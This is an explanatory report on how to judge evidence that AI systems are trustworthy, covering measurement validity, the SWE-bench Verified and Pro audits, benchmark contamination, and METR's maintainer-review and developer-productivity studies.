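# Evidence for AI trustworthiness: tests, performance assessments and impact assessments

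## What it means to have evidence that an AI system is trustworthy

Evidence of AI trustworthiness consists of the tests, studies and reviews that developers, buyers and regulators use to judge whether an AI system does what people may reasonably expect of it. The most familiar kind is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers report these scores when they announce new models, and the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among its indicators for classifying models by risk. But a high score is often weak evidence of how a system will behave in use. Most of the reasons come from measurement theory, which psychologists developed for qualities they could not observe directly, such as personality, and which researchers now apply to AI.

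In this fictitious example, patients send messages to a medical practice through a website, including requests for repeat prescriptions, questions about rashes and, occasionally, descriptions of a possible heart attack. An AI tool reads each message and marks it "urgent" or "routine", and a nurse answers the urgent ones first. The vendor advertises 95% accuracy.

### Trustworthiness and trust

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a joint vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to its notes, verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Even if the message-sorting tool sorted every message perfectly, it would not count as trustworthy under this definition until someone had checked. The notes do not specify which characteristics need checking, since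 these differ by sector and product.

The definition doesn't account for stakeholders' unreasonable expectations. A patient might expect the tool to diagnose the rash, and a manager might expect it never to miss anything. So it is better to treat trustworthiness as the degree to which somebody can show that a system meets *justified* expectations, such as accuracy, safety and fairness.

Trust, as distinct from trustworthiness, is people's attitude to the system. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, describes trust as partly emotional, dependent on context and liable to change with a company's reputation or a person's past experience. Because trust is hard to measure directly, organisations often use indirect measures such as user engagement and customer complaints, which can mislead. If the nurses like the tool's supplier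 and stop opening the routine messages until evening, their trust has risen even though the tool has not changed. A survey of their satisfaction would therefore be evidence about their attitude rather than the tool's quality.

One influential way of dividing trustworthiness into parts comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST is revising it, after a White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The chapter that matters here, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

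- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them
- explainable and interpretable: users can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
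- privacy-enhanced: it limits intrusion into people's lives and data
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users look for discrimination and act on it

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and relates accountability and transparency to all the others. The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect patients' privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse. NIST also holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so a practice cannot make up for a lack of evidence about fairness by collecting more about accuracy.

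Some of the seven are harder to measure than others. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out that a diagnosis is either correct or incorrect, but two clinicians can disagree about whether the same explanation of it is acceptable. This is one reason accuracy dominates published results.

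### Evidence for a particular claim

Nobody can say whether there is evidence that the tool is trustworthy without first specifying what it is supposed to do and where. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates three things that people often confuse: measurements, evaluations and claims. A measurement assigns a value, such as the tool's agreement with the answer key on 950 of 1,000 messages. An evaluation interprets that value, for example as showing that the tool is good at sorting messages of this kind. A claim then asserts or decides something, for example that the practice can safely let the tool set the order of the nurse's work.

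A claim about an AI system may concern a criterion, which can be measured directly, like agreement with a doctor's label, or a construct, an abstract quality like "clinical judgement" that can't. The wider the gap between what is measured and what is claimed, the stronger the evidence has to be. On this view, validity belongs to a claim and its use as well as to the test. Several professional bodies in psychological and educational testing endorse this view, though Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that not all measurement theorists agree with it.

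GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), finds that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. The score gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, which includes medicine and engineering and requires more than choosing from listed answers. It gives very little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, but that is no reason to reject the narrowest claim.

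The system and the setting have to match as well. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, sets out the usual chain of reasoning: a base model scores well on a benchmark, a company builds a product from that model, a person reviews the product's output, and somebody infers that the consequences will be good. Each step concerns a different object. Writing Warr(C) for "inference C has enough support for its declared use", Reynolds states the difficulty like this:

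Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Good evidence for each of two inferences is not enough to support chaining them together. Suppose the vendor shows that its model sorts benchmark messages well, and a hospital shows that its nurses catch most sorting errors. The hospital's nurses may have had five minutes for each message, or may have been correcting a different product whose errors were easier to spot. Even if both studies are sound, the practice may not be able to use them to work out how many urgent messages it will miss. Reynolds recommends checking whether two studies can be combined by comparing their object, population, conditions, outcome and period.

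Vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools retrieved real documents before answering. A later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Tests, performance assessments and impact assessments

Evidence about AI systems comes in three broad kinds, and each answers its own question.

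A test checks whether the system gives acceptable answers to set tasks. A grader, which can be test code, an answer key, another model or a person, decides whether each answer passes. For the message-sorting tool, a test might use 1,000 old messages that doctors have labelled. Tests are easy to repeat and can isolate one ability.

A performance assessment measures how well a system, or people using it, do a real or realistic job. To find out whether urgent patients get a reply sooner, the practice could randomly choose the days on which the nurse uses the tool, then compare waiting times. Random selection strengthens what researchers call internal validity, because it makes the practice less likely to mistake the effect of a quiet week for an effect of the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against concluding from such a trial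 that "AI causes improvement" without stating what the treatment was, which quantity the researchers estimated and over what period. Even a sound result would not establish that the tool helps in other organisations or that the vendor's next version helps.

An impact assessment is a structured analysis of who a system may affect, how, how severely, and what somebody will do about it. If a medical practice uses a triage tool, for example, patients who write poor English might wait longer, and those without internet access might never enter the queue. The practice also needs to decide in advance who is accountable if the tool marks a stroke as routine. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, class accountability as a social principle and consider metrics only for technical and socio-technical principles, such as robustness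 and algorithmic fairness. An accuracy score cannot establish who is responsible for an error, so a test alone is not evidence of accountability.

Researchers have studied the technical performance of AI systems more than they have done human-centred evaluation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a systematic review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluated works covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation, and only 15% combined the two.

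### How a good score can mislead

Six terms describe most of what can go wrong between a number and a conclusion.

| Term | Meaning | A failure in the message-sorting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures | The answer key records how fast staff replied in the past, so the tool scores well by predicting staff habits |
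| External validity | The degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions | The test messages came from young patients in a city; the practice serves a retirement town |
| Measurement reliability | Whether repeating a measurement gives the same result | Two nurses grade the same outputs, and the score is 95% with one and 87% with the other |
| System reliability | Whether the AI system itself behaves consistently, withstands disturbance and fails predictably | One misspelt word turns a message from "urgent" to "routine" |
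| Contamination | The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data | The vendor trained the tool on an archive that included the test messages and their labels |
| Reproducibility | Whether other people get the same result with the same method and materials | The practice cannot repeat the vendor's test because the vendor did not record its settings |

The two kinds of reliability are easy to confuse, partly because NIST uses the word without a qualifier for the system's behaviour, while test designers use it for the measurement. Either kind can exist without the other. A tool that gives different answers to the same messages from day to day may still get about 950 of 1,000 right every day, so its score is steady even though its answers are not. A tool that always gives the same answer to the same message will get an unsteady score if the nurses who grade it disagree.

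Writers also disagree about contamination. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts it among the problems that damage a benchmark's reliability, whereas *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats it as making the benchmark invalid for comparing two versions of a system. The second description seems better, because a system that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time it takes the test, so the score is still reliable.

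A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 test messages are urgent and 950 are routine, and that a fault makes the tool mark every message "routine". The tool would still achieve the vendor's 95% accuracy, and would do so each time the test was repeated. Yet it would miss every urgent message, which is the only thing the practice bought it to catch. The remedy is to report both the share of urgent messages that the tool finds, here zero, and the share of routine messages that it wrongly flags as urgent. NIST also wants measures of accuracy to take account of false positive and false negative rates.

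Some test results are ambiguous even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose the tool now finds nearly all the urgent test messages, but each of them happens to contain a phrase like "chest pain" or "heavy bleeding". The result fits the hypothesis that the tool recognises urgency and the hypothesis that it recognises alarming phrases equally well. Reynolds traces this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who observed that the same evidence always fits rival generalisations that disagree about the next case. A single patient who writes "bit of pressure since breakfast, probably nothing" might separate the two hypotheses, though a thousand more messages in the original style would not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it should measure.

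### What standardising a test can and cannot do

One response to all this is to standardise the tasks, instructions and scoring, and make every developer use them. Without a common test, one vendor might drop ambiguous messages while another counts a wrong label as half right, and each could pick whichever method made its product look best. A common test removes most of that freedom, lets a buyer compare ten tools on the same scale, and allows somebody else to repeat the measurement. Shared benchmarks have also served research well. Salaudeen and colleagues note that training methods which improve results across several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too.

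A standard cannot ensure that a test is relevant to a particular use. If the common test consists of messages from adults, a children's clinic learns little from the ranking, however carefully everyone followed the procedure. Even the word "urgent" must be defined before anyone writes a test item, because it could mean danger to life, the likelihood of getting worse overnight, or severe pain. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, and that people with different expertise should take part in debates about what a concept means. A standards committee can set one meaning of "urgent" for everybody, but that meaning may be wrong for a given clinic.

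Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that static benchmarks face validity problems and that ad hoc, case-by-case evaluations rarely scale. A small practice, for example, cannot run a clinical trial for each piece of software it buys. The sensible approach is probably to narrow the options with a standard test, then gather some local evidence about the tool the practice means to use.

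### Five questions

A reader can apply these distinctions to any piece of evidence, such as a benchmark score, a trial or an audit, by asking five questions. The first two follow Salaudeen and colleagues' advice that policymakers ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

1. **What is claimed?** "95% accurate" is incomplete. A usable claim names the version of the tool, the patients, the job and the standard of success: say, that this version finds at least 90% of the messages that a doctor at this practice would call urgent.

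2. **Was that thing measured?** The answer lies in the tasks and the grader more than in the headline. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam sat without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on the exam would not predict its success with larger numbers.

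3. **How precise is the result?** Suppose that the tool finds 47 of the 50 urgent test messages, or 94%. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range from a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions, runs from about 84% to 98%. The evidence is therefore compatible with a tool that misses one urgent message in seven. The interval reflects only the luck of which messages landed in the sample; it makes no allowance for a bad answer key.

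4. **Does it carry over to real use?** The most direct evidence is a sample from the place of use, such as a few hundred of the practice's own past messages with labels from its own doctors. Deliberate variation helps too. If poor spelling might confuse the tool, someone can misspell the test messages and see whether the labels change.

5. **Who could check it?** A third-party evaluator, meaning a body other than the developer and the customer that tests or reviews a system, brings independence, though Adel and colleagues warn that outside testing carries risks to data privacy. Any checker needs more than a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question. With those in hand, an outsider could discover that the three urgent messages which the tool missed all came from patients over eighty.

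## SWE-bench: a coding test that became the industry standard and was withdrawn

SWE-bench measures how often an AI system can fix real problems in real software. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released it in 2023. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of announcements of leading models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and urged other developers to stop too. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation five months later.

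### How a bug report becomes a test question

Open-source projects usually keep their code in a repository on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an "issue" there. Somebody then writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it as a "pull request". The project's maintainers review the patch and, if satisfied, merge it into the main code. Many pull requests also contain tests, which are short programs that run the changed code and check the result.

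To build the *SWE-bench* coding test, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

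For each task, the model receives the issue's text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch without seeing the tests. The grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of them:

- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, and so check whether the patch solves the problem
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, and so check that the patch has not broken something else

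The model resolves a task only if every test in both sets passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 experiments, resolved 1.96%.

The method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but it uses tests for a purpose their writers did not intend. A programmer who adds tests to a pull request is checking one particular patch, and may test details that no reader of the issue could guess. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test checks that the function warns that the setting is obsolete, using the exact words the maintainers chose in a discussion the model cannot see.

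To remove tasks like this, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the problems. Three developers reviewed each one and scored two possible faults from 0 to 3: an unclear issue, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem that received a 2 or a 3 from even one reviewer, which removed 68.3% of them. From the 540 or so that remained, OpenAI chose 500, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

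The screening also narrowed what the benchmark could measure. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score therefore supports the claim that a model can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects, but buyers may take it as evidence of much more. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees "70%" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the tool.

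### What the February 2026 audit found

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test. The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

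Of the 138 problems, 82 (59.4%) had material flaws. In 35.5% of all the problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the code that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that was not in the description. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a narrow test can reject a correct solution. The task is to make pylint's companion program, which draws diagrams of code, read type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix happened to include a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If a model solves the problem completely but puts the same logic in a function with another name, the import fails and the grader rejects the patch before checking any diagram.

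The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by p. When a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, that remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the benchmark tests all three, although its task description covers only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

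The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because a strong model kept failing them. Such a group is likely to contain more flawed problems, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed.

That minimum is higher than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. They inspected 40 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and extrapolated to the rest. They said they had chosen strict criteria to give an upper bound. So competent reviewers can disagree widely about how many tasks are broken, and audits, like the tests they examine, can vary in reliability.

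If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could resolve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% was already close to that limit.

### What it means when a model recites the answer

Some models were passing problems they should have failed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. It had evidently learned this from material about later versions of Django, which helped it pass.

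OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, human fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the questioned model had revealed. Since GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identifier.

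A recitation like this is good evidence that the text was in the model's training data, because a model cannot work out the exact wording of a stranger's comment through programming skill. It is much weaker evidence that the model would otherwise have failed the task. In one of OpenAI's examples, the issue is a request that Django not query the database when the username is missing, and the fix that GPT-5.2 recited returns early if the username or password is missing. Many programmers would write nearly the same line after reading the issue's title. OpenAI also did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite. A failure to recite a fix would not show that it was absent from a model's training data, because the model might be able to reproduce a function's name but not the whole patch.

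The `edit_only` case is more damaging than the recitations because the remembered detail directly affects the score. It also shows how the benchmark's two defects combine, since a test that requires a name nobody could infer measures memory rather than repair. Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the leading score had gained in six months. Memory may not explain all 31 passes, but its effect on the score could be as large as the progress that developers were using the benchmark to track.

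A simple check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on old and new tasks. Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for example, resolved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones when given the files it needed to edit. With scores so low, the comparison could hardly have detected a small effect. It also could not cover later models, because all the tasks predated them.

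### The replacement had similar faults

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid the weaknesses of Verified (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). It excluded edits of ten lines or fewer, and the average human solution changes 107 lines across about four files. The public part has 731 tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, whose legal conditions Scale AI expected to keep the code out of commercial training data. The company kept another 858 tasks secret and bought private code from start-ups for 276 more.

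Deng and colleagues also tried to make the hidden tests fair by adding human-written requirements to each task and any class and function names that the tests expect. When they removed this extra text, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions, but the extra text may also have made the programming easier by settling design questions in advance.

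Other organisations also moved to Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted it for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks, on which pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, these percentages are shares of the whole public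 set, so the equivalent figure for Verified is its minimum of 16.4%. The figures for Pro may also be too low, since neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged.

Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass. The engineers chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. Such tests raise scores, while narrow and wide tests lower them, and these errors may not cancel out.

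The best result, 80.3%, means the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones even if it solved every sound one. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memory could all have contributed to those passes.

The size of the rise also depends on its starting point. The 23.3% matches a result that Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium effort, limited to 50 turns and a cost of $2. In the same paper's main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%, and the rise from that score is about 37 percentage points instead of 57. Scores on a benchmark like this depend on the model's budget and the software around it, as well as on the model itself. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% with the limits, 41.8% in the main results, and 36.3% on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*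 leaderboard, which allows 250 turns and any cost.

The private tasks do not show how much contamination inflated the public scores. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks in the main results and only 9.1% of those from start-ups, but its public score under the tighter limits was 17.6%, so much of the gap could come from the settings. Deng and colleagues offer another explanation, that company code is harder to navigate. Ganhotra reports that by April 2026 OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 carried a note beside its Pro score saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation.

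Outsiders can check OpenAI's 2024 review of the benchmark more thoroughly than its two audits of 2026. In 2024 OpenAI released all its reviewers' annotations, so anyone could see why a task had been removed. For the 2026 audits it published its findings and some examples but, as Ganhotra points out, no label for each task, so other researchers cannot drop the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. The same standard would apply to developers' internal benchmarks, such as the "Expert-SWE" test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing what was in it.

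### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

Even a perfect set of tests would miss much of what a software project's maintainers want from a patch, such as readable code that follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts of the program alone. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much these criteria change the assessment of AI-written patches.

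METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. For the main analysis, they saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the others as rejected.

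Reviewers are inconsistent, so some rejections would be weak evidence about AI. To estimate how many, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

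On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the scores from the automated tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply averages for the five models:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the patch passed the tests | | 57.6% |
| Tasks on which maintainers would merge the patch | | 22.7% |
| Gap before adjustment | 57.6 − 22.7 | 34.9 points |
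| Merge rate relative to human patches | 22.7 ÷ 0.68 | 33.4% |
| Gap after adjustment | 57.6 − 33.4 | 24.2 points |

The adjustment favors the models, which is fair because the reviewers' inconsistency would otherwise count against them. But it is based on only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and recalculating with those two values gives gaps of about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error leave out this uncertainty. There is a gap at both ends of the interval, but 24.2 points is a less precise estimate of its size than it appears.

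The maintainers' objections ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or failed to solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after reading the reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches.

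The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The evidence on the trend is also weak. Maintainers' acceptance appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

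METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which assumes that the tests almost never reject valid work. It checked 31 failed patches on 27 issues and found valid work rejected on only one issue. OpenAI, by contrast, found unfair tests in more than half of the problems it audited, but those were problems a strong model kept failing, and METR's 27 issues were not randomly selected either. If unfair tests are common, METR's figures understate how many patches maintainers would have accepted, and the true gap is somewhat smaller.

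### Do developers finish sooner?

A company that buys a coding tool mostly wants its programmers to get more done, and neither tests nor reviews of patches measure that. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured it directly in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI tools for, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

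The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to METR, the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. AI therefore slowed these developers down at a time when models scored well on the benchmark, and the developers' own impressions would not have revealed the slowdown.

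The result applied to early-2025 tools used by experts on large projects with high standards. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

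METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, so it probably underestimated the benefit. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this selection worse. Time spent was also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

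METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably getting a larger speed-up than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Random assignment protected the comparison only among tasks that entered the trial, so the results could still be biased by which tasks were left out.

### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

One could still defend SWE-bench as a way of comparing models despite these faults. METR says benchmarks carry useful information and does not object to using them for this purpose. If 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible for every model, they lower every score by the same amount. Suppose model A solves 380 of the other 418 tasks and model B solves 350. Their scores are 76% and 70%, so the better model still ranks first.

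The defence holds only if the faults affect both models equally. Suppose B has also memorised enough to pass 31 of the impossible tasks. B now has 381 passes and overtakes A, although its ability to repair software has not changed.

Differences in the test conditions can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, matters more. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. SWE-bench now has a separate "Bash Only" comparison that gives every model the same set-up. This deals with the problem of test conditions, but the models' training data still differs.

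METR's study is a small test of the defence. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the time a human would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
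| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures. GPT-5 drops from second to joint last, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. The tests could not have revealed this weakness because they did not measure code quality. METR warns that the estimates are unstable, so the exact order in the right-hand column is unreliable.

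SWE-bench rankings are most reliable when the gap between scores is large. Broken or memorised tasks cannot plausibly explain the whole rise from 2% in 2023 to about 80%. A difference of one or two points between rival models, however, could be due to chance. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, sampling of tasks alone gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two models task by task can reduce that uncertainty, but only if both developers publish their results for each task.

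Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade what maintainers care about. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, published *FrontierCode 2.0* in 2026. It scores patches against criteria that build on ones written by open-source maintainers for an earlier version, and a patch that fails an essential criterion gets no credit. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These two also led on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, which had smaller tasks and lower standards. The order below them changed, with SWE-2 falling from 50.0% to 23.9% and dropping behind three models it had beaten on version 1.1.

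## Government guidance on how to test language models

SWE-bench became an industry standard before anyone had agreed on what makes a benchmark sound. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST and an international network of government AI institutes published voluntary advice on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the score. NIST has also published a report on the statistics of test scores and started two evaluation programmes of its own.

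### What most benchmarks leave out

In 2025, Bean and colleagues documented how far common practice falls short. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each article.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. A contested definition is not necessarily a fault, because people disagree about what terms like "harmlessness" mean, and stating one meaning lets readers object to it. Giving no definition is worse, because nobody can tell what a high score on the benchmark would mean.

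Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language question into a working database query. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, but that count is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell from the article whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

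The review's exact percentages also deserve some doubt. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The percentages are presumably less reliable for matters of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, than for whether an article contains a statistical test.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings to find out whether the benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They borrowed two ideas from the social sciences. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different traits. For example, two arithmetic exams should rank a class in roughly the same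 order. If a history exam also produces that order, one of the exams may be measuring something else, such as reading speed.

Social scientists normally compare a new test with one they have already validated. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks, with 17 testing capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 testing safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They dropped eight, four because the leading models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

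Among the safety benchmarks, a model's rank on one benchmark of bias or refusal was often a poor predictor of its rank on another, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, but rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other, so the two kinds of benchmark may not measure different abilities.

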